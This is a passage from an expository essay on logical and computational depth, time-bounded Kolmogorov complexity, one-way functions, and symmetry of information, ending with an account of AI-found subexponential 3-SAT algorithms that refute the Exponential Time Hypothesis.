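Let x be the 10,000-bit diagonal string and r a record of 10,000 coin tosses. As before, y has a 0 wherever x and r agree and a 1 wherever they differ. A blank tape is shallow relative to r, because a trivial program can erase r quickly. The string y is as random as r, so it is shallow relative to a blank tape. But y is deep relative to r. With r available, the 2,000-bit recipe for x is enough to compute y, though only very slowly. The program that contains all 10,000 bits of y no longer counts toward y's depth, because r makes about 8,000 of those bits avoidable. Erasing r removes the information needed to avoid them.

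The example also shows why the slow growth law has to allow for luck. Someone who has r and writes y next to it quickly turns a shallow string into a deep pair, because comparing the two reveals x. But the program that does this has to contain y, and coin tosses would produce the right 10,000 bits with a probability of only 2^(−10,000).

### How rare strongly deep sequences are

Juedes and colleagues proved that a sequence of coin tosses has probability zero of being strongly deep. The slow growth law implies that a program with a computable time limit can't turn the coin tosses into a deep sequence either.

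Bienvenu and Porter extended this to programs without any time limit. They proved that a program that uses coin tosses has zero probability of producing a strongly deep sequence, which is one deeper than every computable limit. For any single computable limit, however, some such program has a positive probability of producing a sequence that is deeper than that limit in all but finitely many of its beginnings.

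Many familiar objects in logic are nevertheless strongly deep. Bienvenu and Porter show this for the list of answers to any yes-or-no question about programs, such as whether a program halts on every input, provided that the answer depends only on what the program computes and is not the same for every program. Any complete and consistent extension of the standard axioms of arithmetic, meaning one that decides every arithmetical statement without contradicting itself, is also strongly deep.

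### Useful sequences are deep

Bennett argued that because the halting sequence contains so little information, its usefulness comes from its depth. Juedes and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They call a sequence weakly useful if programs that consult it can solve more than a negligible share of all solvable problems within one fixed computable time limit. A set of problems is negligible if one computable betting strategy could win unlimited sums by betting on the successive answers to any problem in the set. Without a sequence to consult, programs with any given computable time limit can solve only a negligible share of solvable problems.

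They proved that every weakly useful sequence is strongly deep. The proof uses the fact that, for any computable time limit, nearly every solvable problem has a sequence of answers deeper than that limit. A weakly useful sequence gives quick access to the answers for more than a negligible share of these problems, so at least one of them must have answers that deep. By the slow growth law, the useful sequence must be deep too.

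Lathrop and Lutz (1999), in *Recursive Computational Depth*, proved that the converse is false by constructing a strongly deep sequence that is not weakly useful. In a weakly useful sequence, a program that has found some of the structure can always find more if given a longer but still computable amount of time. In the sequence they constructed, a certain computable amount of time is enough for a program to find nearly all the structure that any computable amount of time could reveal, although an unlimited amount remains.

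*Lowness and Logical Depth* gives another reason not to equate depth with usefulness. It proves that a deep set can be "superlow", which means that it is very weak as a source of answers. The halting problem for programs that can consult such a set is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. Many superlow sets behave almost like computable sets, so one could reasonably have guessed that all superlow sets were shallow.

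## The output of a pseudorandom generator: time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Encryption software runs them constantly. ChaCha20, a cipher that protects much of the traffic on the web, puts a 256-bit key, some constants and a counter into a small table, then scrambles the table in twenty rounds of additions, rotations and exclusive-ors. Each table supplies 512 bits of output. The program then raises the counter by one and starts again from the key. After 15,625 tables it has produced eight million bits, or one megabyte, in a few thousandths of a second.

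Cryptographers believe that ChaCha20 is a pseudorandom generator, but nobody has proved that any program is one. Such a proof would also establish P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

Suppose the code for ChaCha20 takes 5,000 bits. Together with a 256-bit seed and the length of the output, it makes a program of about 5,300 bits that prints a megabyte of pseudorandom data. The Kolmogorov complexity of that megabyte is therefore at most about 5,300 bits, compared with about eight million for a megabyte of coin tosses. Its time-bounded complexity is also low, because the program runs fast. Nobody without the seed can find the program in a reasonable time, but the time limit applies only to running it.

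### Two ways to charge for time

The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. For a string of n bits, the limit might be n² steps. Raising the limit never increases K^t(x), which eventually equals K(x).

The million-bit string from the earlier example has three programs: one of 1,000 bits that takes 10^12 steps, one of 1,050 bits that takes 10^9, and a print program of 1,000,020 bits that takes 10^6. Its K^t is 1,000,020 with a limit of 10^6 steps, 1,050 with a limit of 10^9, and 1,000 with a limit of 10^12.

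Levin complexity, written Kt without the superscript, has no fixed time limit. It is the minimum, over all programs that print x, of the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. The sums for the three programs are about 1,040, 1,080 and 1,000,040, so Kt is about 1,040. Doubling the running time adds one to this sum, as does one extra bit of program. The two count equally because allowing one more bit in a search for programs doubles the number to try. Levin's universal search runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length.

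K^t is sensitive to the choice of computer. On a machine half as fast, the 1,050-bit program needs 2 × 10^9 steps, which exceeds the limit of 10^9, so K^t at that limit jumps from 1,050 to 1,000,020. The values on the two machines agree to within a constant only if the slower machine gets more time. Because the slowdown between two computers can be polynomial, theorems about K^t usually cover all polynomial limits. Kt changes less between computers because squaring every running time only doubles the logarithms, which raises Kt in the example from 1,040 to 1,080.

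### Computable, but apparently not quickly

Unlike K, K^t is computable, because no program has to run for more than t steps. To compute K^t(x) for an n-bit string x, we can run for t steps every program no longer than the one that stores x and prints it, then take the length of the shortest program that outputs x. This search takes time exponential in n, because there are more than 2^n such programs.

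In the 1960s, before the theory of NP-completeness existed, Soviet mathematicians were studying whether computing K^t requires brute-force search. As of *Hardness Along the Boundary* (Liu and Pass, 2025), no known general algorithm was appreciably better than brute force. The only known improvement used circuits designed separately for each input length n, of size about 2^(4n/5).

A proof that K^t is hard to compute would show that P ≠ NP. Anyone can check a short, fast program for x by running it, so if P = NP, a fast algorithm could also find the shortest one. There is some evidence that computing K^t is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Liu and Pass (2021), in *On One-way Functions from NP-Complete Problems*, proved that the conditional version K^t(x|z), where the program receives z as input, is NP-complete. For K^t itself, Rahul Ilango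 has a proof only in an idealized model in which all programs can consult the same random function.

### A short, fast program that nobody can find

Someone who knows that the megabyte came from ChaCha20 could try all 2^256 seeds, but a billion computers, each testing a billion seeds a second, would need more than 10^41 times the age of the universe to finish.

An algorithm that quickly computed K^t for every string would break the generator, even without finding the seed. It would return a small number for the generator's output and almost certainly a number near eight million for coin tosses. Fewer than one in 2^7,000,000 of all eight-million-bit strings has a program of 5,300 bits or fewer, so this would be a fast and reliable test for telling the two apart. By definition, no such test exists for a pseudorandom generator.

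Bennett called an object cryptic if finding its short description takes a long time. Depth concerns the opposite direction, from the description to the object. Semenov and colleagues describe an example that is slow in that direction, the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1. Its description is short, but to get the number from it we have to factor 2^136 + 1. A laptop now does this in under a second, but for many exponents in the thousands nobody has found the complete factorization. Recognizing the prime if somebody supplied it would be much easier, because we could try one exponent N after another and check whether the prime divides 2^N + 1.

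| Object | Producing it from a short description | Finding that description | To a fast observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Quick | Quick | Regular |
| Coin tosses | Quick, by copying | Quick, since nothing much shorter exists | Random |
| A million digits of pi | Seconds | Quick for anyone who thinks of pi | Regular, if the observer calculates pi |
| Largest prime factor of 2^N + 1, for large N | Often infeasible | Quick to guess, by trying exponents | Regular, if the observer tries exponents |
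| Output of a pseudorandom generator | Quick | Infeasible without the seed, as far as anyone knows | Random |

The generator's output is shallow but cryptic, meaning that a short program produces it quickly but is hard to find from the output. K^t is low for this string, as it is for the zeros, because K^t depends only on whether such a program exists. How random the string looks also depends on what the observer can find out. Time-bounded entropy takes this into account, and by that measure nearly all of the eight million bits are unpredictable.

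### One-way functions and the average string

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical outputs. The best-known candidate is the multiplication of two large primes, which a large quantum computer could invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but pseudorandom generators, private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible if and only if they do.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that the existence of one-way functions is also equivalent to K^t being mildly hard to compute on average, for any polynomial time limit a little longer than n. "Mildly" means that for some fixed polynomial p(n), every fast randomized algorithm gets K^t wrong for at least one in p(n) of the n-bit strings, once n is large enough. If p(n) = n², for example, each algorithm would need to fail on only one in a trillion of the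 strings that are a million bits long.

The condition must allow for a very high success rate because guessing works well. Most strings are incompressible, so an algorithm that always answers "n" is off by at most about 40 bits on all but one in a trillion million-bit strings. Liu and Pass showed that any fast algorithm that did even slightly better than such guessing could be used to invert every supposed one-way function.

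In one direction, the proof builds a one-way function out of K^t. The function takes a number ℓ and a random string slightly longer than n bits. It runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program prints. Inverting it means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints a given string z within t steps. Anyone who could always do this could compute K^t(z) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3, … until the inversion succeeded.

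However, an inverter that occasionally fails might fail on just the strings that matter. Liu and Pass ruled this out with a counting argument. If K^t(z) = w, a random input selects the length w with probability about 1/n, and then contains the right program with probability at least 2^(−w). Since w is at most n plus a constant, the function outputs the pair (w, z) at least about 1/n times as often as coin tosses produce z. Therefore, if the inverter fails on much less than a 1/n share of the function's outputs, the computed value of K^t is correct for most strings. This shows only that the function is hard to invert on a small share of its outputs. Andrew Yao proved that applying such a function to many inputs at once gives a proper one-way function.

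In the other direction, a one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator, and computing K^t for every string would break the generator, as before. But an algorithm that is right only on average might be wrong on all the generator's outputs, because they can be a tiny fraction of all strings. The ChaCha20 program, for example, produces at most 2^256 of the 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte strings. Liu and Pass therefore constructed a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses very little of the seed's randomness. For strings of a million bits, a generator that added 60 bits could produce about one string in 10^18, which is one in n³ where n is the string's length. An algorithm that errs on a much smaller fraction of strings than that must be right on most of the outputs, so it would still distinguish them from coin tosses.

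The theorem is about what happens as strings and seeds get longer. A proof that K^t is mildly hard would show that some secure generator exists, but not that ChaCha20 or any other cipher in use is one.

### From average strings to the worst case

A problem can be hard in the worst case and still be of no use to cryptographers, who need hard instances that a computer can generate quickly. In 2025 Liu and Pass narrowed this gap in *Hardness Along the Boundary*, using a problem restricted to strings that are random or very nearly so. The problem has two polynomial time limits, one longer than the other. For strings of a million bits, the task is to tell two groups apart. In the first, K^t is at least 999,999 under the longer limit. In the second, K^t is at most 999,998 under the shorter limit but more than about 999,980 under the longer one. Under an assumption that restricts how much certain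 exponential-time computations can be sped up, they proved that one-way functions exist exactly when this problem is hard in the worst case for all such pairs of time limits.

The proof starts from the 2020 method of computing K^t with an inverter. Liu and Pass showed that, for any constant c, a fast program can generate the strings on which the method fails, each with n^c times the probability that coin tosses would give it. Under their assumption, any string this probable has a fast program about n − c log n bits long. The method therefore fails only on strings that are too compressible to belong to the boundary problem.

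Their assumption was new and rather strong. In a second paper, *One-way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (2025), Liu and Pass replaced it with the standard assumption that some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. They needed no assumption for a version of K^t whose programs may toss coins, provided that the same program prints x with high probability.

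It remains open whether ordinary worst-case hardness of K^t would be enough. Many problems are as hard on boundary cases as they are overall. For example, we can make an unsatisfiable logical formula easier to satisfy by replacing its clauses one at a time with clauses that are always true. Just before the formula becomes satisfiable, it is a boundary case that an algorithm for such cases will detect. The same approach may fail for K^t. We can make a string more complex by replacing its bits with random ones, but its complexity under the shorter time limit may cross the threshold before its complexity under the longer one reaches the boundary region.

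*Cryptographic Implications of Worst-Case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu, Mazor and Pass, 2026) derives a weaker kind of pseudorandom generator from the worst-case hardness of a related problem, which leaves a gap between the low and high values of K^t, together with further assumptions. The generator fools fast tests only for some distribution of seeds, and perhaps no fast program can sample that distribution. An encryption program could not use the generator without a way to choose the seeds.

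### A number and its prime factors

Without time limits, two objects always contain about the same amount of information about each other. If x and y are each n bits long, then

K(y) + K(x|y) ≈ K(x,y),

with an error of order log n. This is symmetry of information, which Kolmogorov and Levin proved in 1967. The sum can't be much smaller than K(x,y), because a program for y followed by a program that computes x from y prints both.

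The proof of the other half uses a search. Let m = K(x,y). Given y and m, we can run all programs of up to m bits and list every string that one of them prints together with y. If the list has 2^e entries, x's position in it takes e bits to write down, so K(x|y) is at most about e. Programs of up to m bits print at most about 2^m pairs, so at most about 2^(m−e) strings can have lists this long. We can identify y by its position among those strings, so K(y) is at most about m − e. Adding the two bounds shows that K(y) + K(x|y) is at most about K(x,y).

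Let N be the product of two random 1,024-bit primes, p and q. The pair (p,q) has a complexity of a little over 2,000 bits, and so does N. A short program can multiply the primes, and another can recover them from N by trying every divisor, so N contains all the information about its factors.

Suppose instead that programs may run for only 2^40 steps, or about 18 minutes at a billion steps a second. Multiplication is still easy. If a program with k bits of hints could factor N within the limit, then trying every hint would factor N in about 2^(k+40) steps. By the usual estimate, factoring a number of this size takes about 2^112 steps. If no faster method exists, k must be at least about 72. A 1,024-bit hint is enough, because the hint can be p, and dividing N by p gives q. K^t(N) + K^t(p,q|N) is therefore dozens of bits larger than K^t(p,q,N), although without a time limit the two would match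 to within a constant.

Bennett's example of shared information is a pane of glass smashed with a hammer, whose pieces have matching surfaces. Either surface can be computed quickly from the other. With N and its factors, only multiplying the factors to get N is quick, and knowing how to multiply doesn't make factoring fast enough. This weakens the information ceiling, because a program that holds N and eventually factors it gains almost no Kolmogorov complexity but can then read messages encrypted with N. The factoring takes about 2^112 steps, so the example shows that computation can add ability, but not that a real machine could finish this computation.

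A gap refutes a law that allows an error of order log n only if it outgrows every multiple of log n as the numbers get longer, so a few dozen bits at one size isn't enough. *Resource Bounded Symmetry of Information Revisited* applies the argument about hints to any function that is easy to compute. If symmetry held to within δ(n) bits under polynomial time limits, somebody could invert every such function in about 2^δ(n) steps. Known algorithms factor n-bit numbers in 2^(O(√n)) steps, so the difficulty of factoring doesn't rule out symmetry with an error somewhat larger than √n.

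### When symmetry fails

Luc Longpré and co-authors showed in the 1990s that one-way functions cannot exist if symmetry of information holds under polynomial time limits. In *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information*, Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023) proved that one-way functions exist exactly when symmetry of information for programs that use randomness fails on average over pairs of strings that some fast program can generate.

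When memory is limited instead of time, symmetry of information still holds if one side of the equation gets somewhat more memory than the other, because an exhaustive search can reuse the same memory for each attempt. *Symmetry of information for space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity* (2025) extends such results, and notes that a time-bounded version of its theorem would contradict the existence of one-way functions.

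Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Synergies Between Complexity Theory and Nondeterministic Kolmogorov Complexity* that symmetry also returns, on average, if programs may guess as well as toss coins. A guessing program succeeds if some guess leads to the right output and no guess leads to a wrong one. Such a program can factor N quickly by guessing p and checking that it divides N.

Most of these results leave open whether symmetry fails for ordinary programs, because that depends on whether one-way functions exist. Detlef Ronneburger proved in 2004 that symmetry fails for Levin's Kt. His argument needs a hard string that brute force can construct, but brute force with random choices may produce a different string on every run.

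Hu, Manor and Oliveira (2026), in *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations*, found another way to prove it for randomized Kt, written rKt, where a program may toss coins but must print x with a probability of at least 2/3. For every constant c, there are infinitely many lengths n with n-bit strings x and y such that

rKt(x|y) > rKt(x,y) − rKt(y) + (log n)^c.

The proof assumes that symmetry holds with a smaller error and derives an algorithm that cannot exist. Under this assumption, x and a few extra bits are enough to find the best program for x. The assumption also implies that every string has a nearly optimal program that is fairly fast. To show this, Hu and colleagues split the string in half, use symmetry to show that at least one half has a fast description, and repeat this on the other half. An algorithm could then list the candidate programs for x, run them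 all, and estimate rKt(x) in a little more than polynomial time. But Igor Oliveira had proved in 2019 that no randomized algorithm that fast can distinguish strings with very low rKt from strings with nearly maximal rKt.

This result doesn't show that one-way functions exist. Kt and rKt allow programs that run for exponentially long, adding one bit to the measure each time the running time doubles, and such programs can be hard to find even if one-way functions don't exist. The result also concerns the worst case, and an error as large as n^ε remains possible. Hu and colleagues did prove that symmetry fails on average. For every constant C, they found a fast method that, at infinitely many lengths, generates pairs for which symmetry fails by at least C log n bits, with a probability that shrinks only polynomially. The method depends on C. For a related measure whose programs can consult a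 public random string, a single method that worked for every C and at all large lengths would prove that one-way functions exist.

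## Satisfying assignments and a new 3-SAT algorithm: computational depth

Factoring a number is hard, but checking a proposed factor is easy. The same is true of many problems about Boolean formulas, which are statements built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A satisfying assignment gives every variable a value that makes the whole formula true.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The task is to decide whether any assignment satisfies every clause. A China Science Daily article, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), compares the variables to switches and the clauses to rules about their positions. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, while 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

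3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would prove that P = NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the similar problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 lookups, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying all groups. Whether P = NP is still an open question.

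A satisfying assignment for n variables is a string of n bits, so it has both a Kolmogorov complexity and a time-bounded complexity. The difference between these complexities limits how long it takes to find a solution.

### Depth in bits instead of steps

Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, define the computational depth of a string x under a time limit t as

depth^t(x) = K^t(x) − K(x).

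This is the number of extra bits a program needs to print x within the time limit. The earlier million-bit string with three programs has a computational depth of 999,020 bits for a limit of 10^6 steps, 50 bits for a limit of 10^9, and zero for a limit of 10^12. Logical depth instead fixes the number of extra bits and gives a time in steps.

Because a print program is always available, the computational depth of an n-bit string cannot be much more than n bits. Logical depth has no such limit, and for some strings it exceeds any computable function of their length. However, the smaller scale means that computational depth does not show whether the shortest program exceeds the time limit by an hour or a billion years.

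Coin tosses have almost no computational depth, since their shortest program is roughly the print program. The output of a pseudorandom generator has little depth either, because for most seeds even a slow program cannot be much shorter than the fast generator and its seed. The 10,000-bit diagonal string has a K of at most 2,000 bits but, with a limit of 2^10,000 steps, a K^t of at least 5,000 bits, so its depth is at least 3,000 bits.

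### How many strings are deep

Antunes and colleagues proved that for any ε between 0 and 1, at least 2^(εn) strings of n bits have a computational depth of at least

(1 − ε)n − c log n

under a limit of 2^n steps. With n = 1,000 and ε = 1/10, for example, at least 2^100 strings have a depth of 900 bits, minus a small multiple of 10.

The proof resembles the diagonal construction. We run every program of up to n − 2 bits for 2^n steps and cross out every n-bit string that any of them prints. There are fewer than 2^(n−1) such programs, so more than half of all n-bit strings remain. Each of these has a K^t of at least n − 1, because no shorter program prints it within 2^n steps. We then take the first 2^(εn) of them in alphabetical order. Specifying one takes εn bits for its position in the list and about log n more for the number n. Its K is therefore at most about εn, and subtracting this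 from n − 1 gives a lower bound on its depth.

Apart from the logarithmic terms, there cannot be more strings this deep, because an n-bit string with a depth of d bits has a K of at most about n − d, and there are only about 2^(n−d) programs that short. About one in 2^900 of all 1,000-bit strings is therefore 900 bits deep. There are very many deep strings, but coin tosses would almost never produce one.

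### Why shallow solutions are easy to find

In *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find*, Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006) proved that if a formula has a satisfying assignment of low computational depth, a simple randomized search will find a satisfying assignment. The search generates a short program at random, runs it for t steps with the formula as input, and checks whether the output satisfies the formula. If not, it tries another program.

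Suppose that a formula φ has a satisfying assignment w with K^t(w|φ) = 30 and K(w|φ) = 10. Then at least one of the roughly 2^30 programs of length 30 prints w within t steps. If only one worked, the search would need about a billion tries. But then w could be described briefly as "the one satisfying assignment that a program of up to 30 bits prints within t steps". A slow program could find w from this description by trying all the candidates, so K(w|φ) would be only a few bits rather than 10.

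Since K(w|φ) is 10, other satisfying assignments must also have fast programs of up to 30 bits. If there are N such assignments, including w, we can describe w by its position in a list of them, which takes log N bits. So log N must be at least about 10, and at least about 2^10 of the 2^30 programs print a satisfying assignment. That is one program in 2^20, so the search needs about a million tries. If each try takes a million steps, the search takes about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second.

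In general, the number of tries is about

2^(K^t(w|φ)) / 2^(K(w|φ)) = 2^(depth^t(w|φ)),

ignoring smaller factors, such as the one for guessing how long the programs should be. If the depth is at most a fixed multiple of log t + log n, the total time is polynomial in t and n. The search doesn't need to know either complexity, and it will probably return a solution other than w. Levin's universal search does without the coin tosses, but it may have to go through most of the 2^30 programs before it reaches one that works.

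A solution can be complex without being hard to find. If K^t(w|φ) and K(w|φ) are both 500, the formula has about 2^500 solutions with 500-bit programs, and a large share of random programs will print one. The hard cases are solutions that a short program can print slowly but no short program can print quickly. For example, a formula can express that a 256-bit key encrypts a known message to a known ciphertext. If only one key fits, K(w|φ) is a few bits, because a program can try all the keys. Without a faster way to break the cipher, K^t(w|φ) is about 256, and the random search takes about 2^256 tries.

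*Computational Depth* also defines a measure of this difference between recognizing a string and producing it. The measure is K^t(x) minus the length of the shortest fast program that accepts x and rejects every other string. In the key example, a program that accepts w only has to evaluate φ, so it is very short, and the difference is again about 256 bits. The paper proves that if a large enough fraction of a formula's solutions have a small difference, a randomized algorithm can find a solution in quasipolynomial time, for example n^(log n).

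Assuming that good pseudorandom generators exist, Antunes and colleagues proved the converse of the 2006 theorem, that any formula a fast randomized algorithm can solve has a shallow solution. The algorithm can replace its coin tosses with the generator's output on a seed of about log n bits. The formula, the algorithm and the seed together determine a solution, so the solution's K^t given the formula is only about log n.

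Without such generators, the converse may fail. BPP is the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve with a small chance of error. EXP is the class that ordinary, non-randomized algorithms can solve in exponential time, and UP is the class whose solutions are quick to check and unique if they exist. If BPP, EXP and UP were equal, randomized algorithms could solve some formulas that no fast ordinary algorithm could. Those formulas could not all have solutions with a K^t of about log n, because a fast ordinary algorithm could then find the solutions by trying every program of that length.

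### Time exponential in depth

Computational depth also shows how long an algorithm can afford to take on rare inputs. An algorithm may be fast on average although it is very slow on some inputs, and whether this is so depends on how often those inputs come up. The time-bounded universal distribution gives each string x the probability

m^t(x) = 2^(−K^t(x)),

so strings with short, fast programs come up most often.

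Let T(x) be the running time of an algorithm on input x, and |x| the length of x. In Levin's definition, T is polynomial on average if, for some ε > 0, the sum of

T(x)^ε / |x| × (probability of x)

over all inputs is finite. The small exponent ε is there because an ordinary average is fragile. Squaring every running time can make a finite average infinite, although it turns a polynomial into another polynomial.

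Antunes and colleagues proved that T is polynomial on average over m^t exactly when

T(x) ≤ 2^(O(depth^t(x) + log |x|)).

On an input with a depth of 20 bits, such an algorithm can take about 2^20 (or a fixed power of that) times a polynomial in the input's length, measured in steps.

One direction takes a single line. Suppose the algorithm takes 2^(depth^t(x)) steps on every input. Multiplying this by the probability of x gives

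2^(K^t(x) − K(x)) × 2^(−K^t(x)) = 2^(−K(x)),

and these numbers add up to at most 1, because they cannot exceed the probabilities with which coin tosses produce the shortest programs. An input with K^t = 50 and K = 30, for example, comes up with probability 2^(−50). Even if the algorithm spends 2^20 steps on it, the input contributes only 2^(−30) to the sum.

The other direction starts with all inputs of length n that have K^t = j and a running time of about 2^i. If there are 2^r of them, each has K at most about r, because its position in a list of them identifies it. Its depth is therefore at least about j − r. Together the inputs have probability 2^(r−j), so the sum can stay finite only if 2^(εi) is at most about 2^(j−r), up to a polynomial factor. The running time 2^i is therefore at most exponential in the depth plus log n.

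Ming Li and Paul Vitányi had earlier proved that if each string has probability 2^(−K(x)), with no time limit on the programs that define K, an algorithm runs in polynomial time on average only if it does so on every input. A slow program can search for the n-bit input on which the algorithm takes longest, so that input has a K of only about log n. It is therefore common enough that if the algorithm takes more than polynomial time on it, the average does too. With a time limit, the worst input may have a K^t much higher than its K, which makes it rare under the time-limited distribution. As t grows, K^t approaches K, depth approaches zero, and the theorem of Antunes and colleagues becomes Li and Vitányi's.

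The theorem also applies to more ordinary sources of inputs. If an algorithm's running time is exponential in the input's depth under a polynomial time limit, then the algorithm runs in polynomial time on average over every distribution whose cumulative probabilities a fast program can compute. In the other direction, if a problem is easy on average over every distribution that a fast randomized program can sample, then some algorithm solves it in time exponential in depth. These statements are not exact converses because, if one-way functions exist, fast programs can sample some distributions whose probabilities no fast program can compute.

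### A slow growth law that needs an assumption

Bennett proved his slow growth law for logical depth without unproved assumptions. For computational depth, Antunes and colleagues proved a similar law only on the condition that good pseudorandom generators exist. If a fast program f turns an n-bit string x into y, then

depth^t'(y) ≤ depth^t(x) + O(log n),

where t is any polynomial time limit and t' is another polynomial that depends on t.

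Unlike the generators that encryption uses, these stretch a seed of only O(log n) bits to n bits, so anyone can try all the seeds in polynomial time. They therefore have to run for longer than the tests they fool. Adam Klivans and Dieter van Melkebeek showed that such generators exist if, for some ε > 0, there are problems that a program can solve in 2^n steps but not with only 2^(εn) bits of memory. Their generators fool small circuits even if some of the gates can solve any problem that requires only polynomial memory.

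Suppose that K(x) = 1,000, K^t(x) = 1,020 and K(y) = 400, so the depth of x is 20 bits. Since y is easy to compute from x, symmetry of information gives K(x|y) ≈ 1,000 − 400 = 600. By the same counting as before, f must map about 2^600 strings to y that have fast programs of up to 1,020 bits. So about one in 2^420 of all programs of up to 1,020 bits outputs a string that f maps to y.

A fixed random list of slightly more than 2^420 programs almost certainly contains one that leads to y, and that program's position in the list takes about 420 bits to write down. If a fast program could look up any entry, the time-bounded complexity of y would be at most about 420 bits. Its depth would then be at most 20 bits, like that of x. Storing the list would take far too much space, but the pseudorandom generator can produce any entry from a short seed, which accounts for the extra O(log n) bits.

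The law fails if BPP = EXP, which hardly anyone believes but nobody has ruled out. Let y be the first n-bit string with K^t(y) ≥ n. A slow program can find y by going through all strings, so K(y) is at most about log n and the depth of y is almost n. The search takes exponential time, but if BPP = EXP, a fast randomized algorithm could also compute y. Let r be the coin tosses that this algorithm uses. They are incompressible and therefore shallow. Running the algorithm with r as its coin tosses is a fast deterministic function that turns the shallow string r into the deep string y.

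This does not contradict Bennett's law, because y would be shallow by his final definition. The algorithm with r appended is a long but fast program for y, and almost none of its bits are avoidable. If BPP = EXP, y would therefore be one of the "deterministically deep but probabilistically shallow" objects that Bennett suspected might exist. Antunes and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from the two definitions.

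The assumption about generators also gives a rule for computations in several stages. The depth of y given z is at most the depth of x given z, plus the depth of y given both x and z, plus O(log n). The second stage has to keep z. In Bennett's example, two quick steps do not make one quick step because a record of coin tosses is erased between them, and Antunes and colleagues conjecture that computational depth is not transitive in that situation either. Their rule also fails if BPP = EXP.

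### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computational depth compares one solution or input with another, while the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about the hardest formulas. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. Under the stronger version, SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT, where clauses have k alternatives, in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

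In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that refute both. Fortnow, who helped to introduce computational depth, describes OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For any fixed k, the algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables and m clauses in

(n + m)^(O(1)) × 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. The ratio log log n / √(log n) approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. It falls very slowly. For a thousand variables the ratio is still about 1, and for 2^10,000 variables it is about 0.13, before multiplying by the constant hidden in the O.

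Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments. Both companies published versions in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's method works. The algorithm first turns the counting problem into a sum over a network in which every node is connected to every other. Roughly, each node stands for a group of clauses, and each connection carries bits on which two groups have to agree. Each node has a table with a 1 for every combination of bits that satisfies its clauses and a 0 for every other. For any setting of the bits, the product of the entries from all the tables is 1 only if all the clauses hold, so adding up these products over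 every setting gives the number of solutions.

With three nodes, this sum is the trace of a product of three matrices, which fast matrix multiplication computes more quickly than going through all the terms. For larger networks, the algorithm rewrites the condition that nodes agree as an exact sum of positive and negative terms, each with its own efficient order of calculation. It then merges groups of nodes and applies the same steps to the merged network.

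Each level of this recursion squares the number of nodes the method can handle and divides the exponent by about √2. Two levels therefore halve the exponent and raise the number of nodes to its fourth power, which quadruples its logarithm. This relationship produces the √(log n) in the running time. To make the exponent ten times smaller, the logarithm of the network's size must grow a hundredfold.

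Neither algorithm is practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's parameters that even the better of its two algorithms tries all assignments on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's proved bound for general 3-SAT beats the best older algorithms only on inputs with at least about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. His improvements lower this threshold to 2^(8.6 × 10^9), and he calculates that no algorithm built on the same kind of recursion can beat the older ones below about 2^6,000 variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the refutation will beat the clause-learning methods that practical solvers use.

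### What the search added

Stephen Cook's 1971 paper made satisfiability a central problem of computer science, and ETH had its precise form by 1999. The definitions settled whether the hypothesis was true, but nobody knew the answer. In principle, a fairly short program could have found it by listing all formal proofs in order of length until it reached one that proved or refuted the hypothesis. The first refutation on that list therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, as does the largest prime factor of a huge number with a short formula. The AI models' search gave people an algorithm and a proof they could check. They could not have obtained these by running the short program, because it would never have finished in practice.

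Nobody has shown that the refutation is computationally deep. That would require proving that no short program can print it quickly, and such a program may exist undiscovered.

Finding a proof is a satisfiability problem, because a program can turn a theorem and a maximum proof length into a formula whose satisfying assignments are the valid proofs up to that length. Fortnow recalls an old joke that a proof of P = NP would earn all seven Millennium Prizes, because a fast algorithm for satisfiability could find the other six proofs. If P ≠ NP, the theorem about shallow solutions suggests that a search can still find a proof that has low depth relative to what the searcher already has. This is only an analogy for a single proof, since the theorem concerns how running times grow with formula size.

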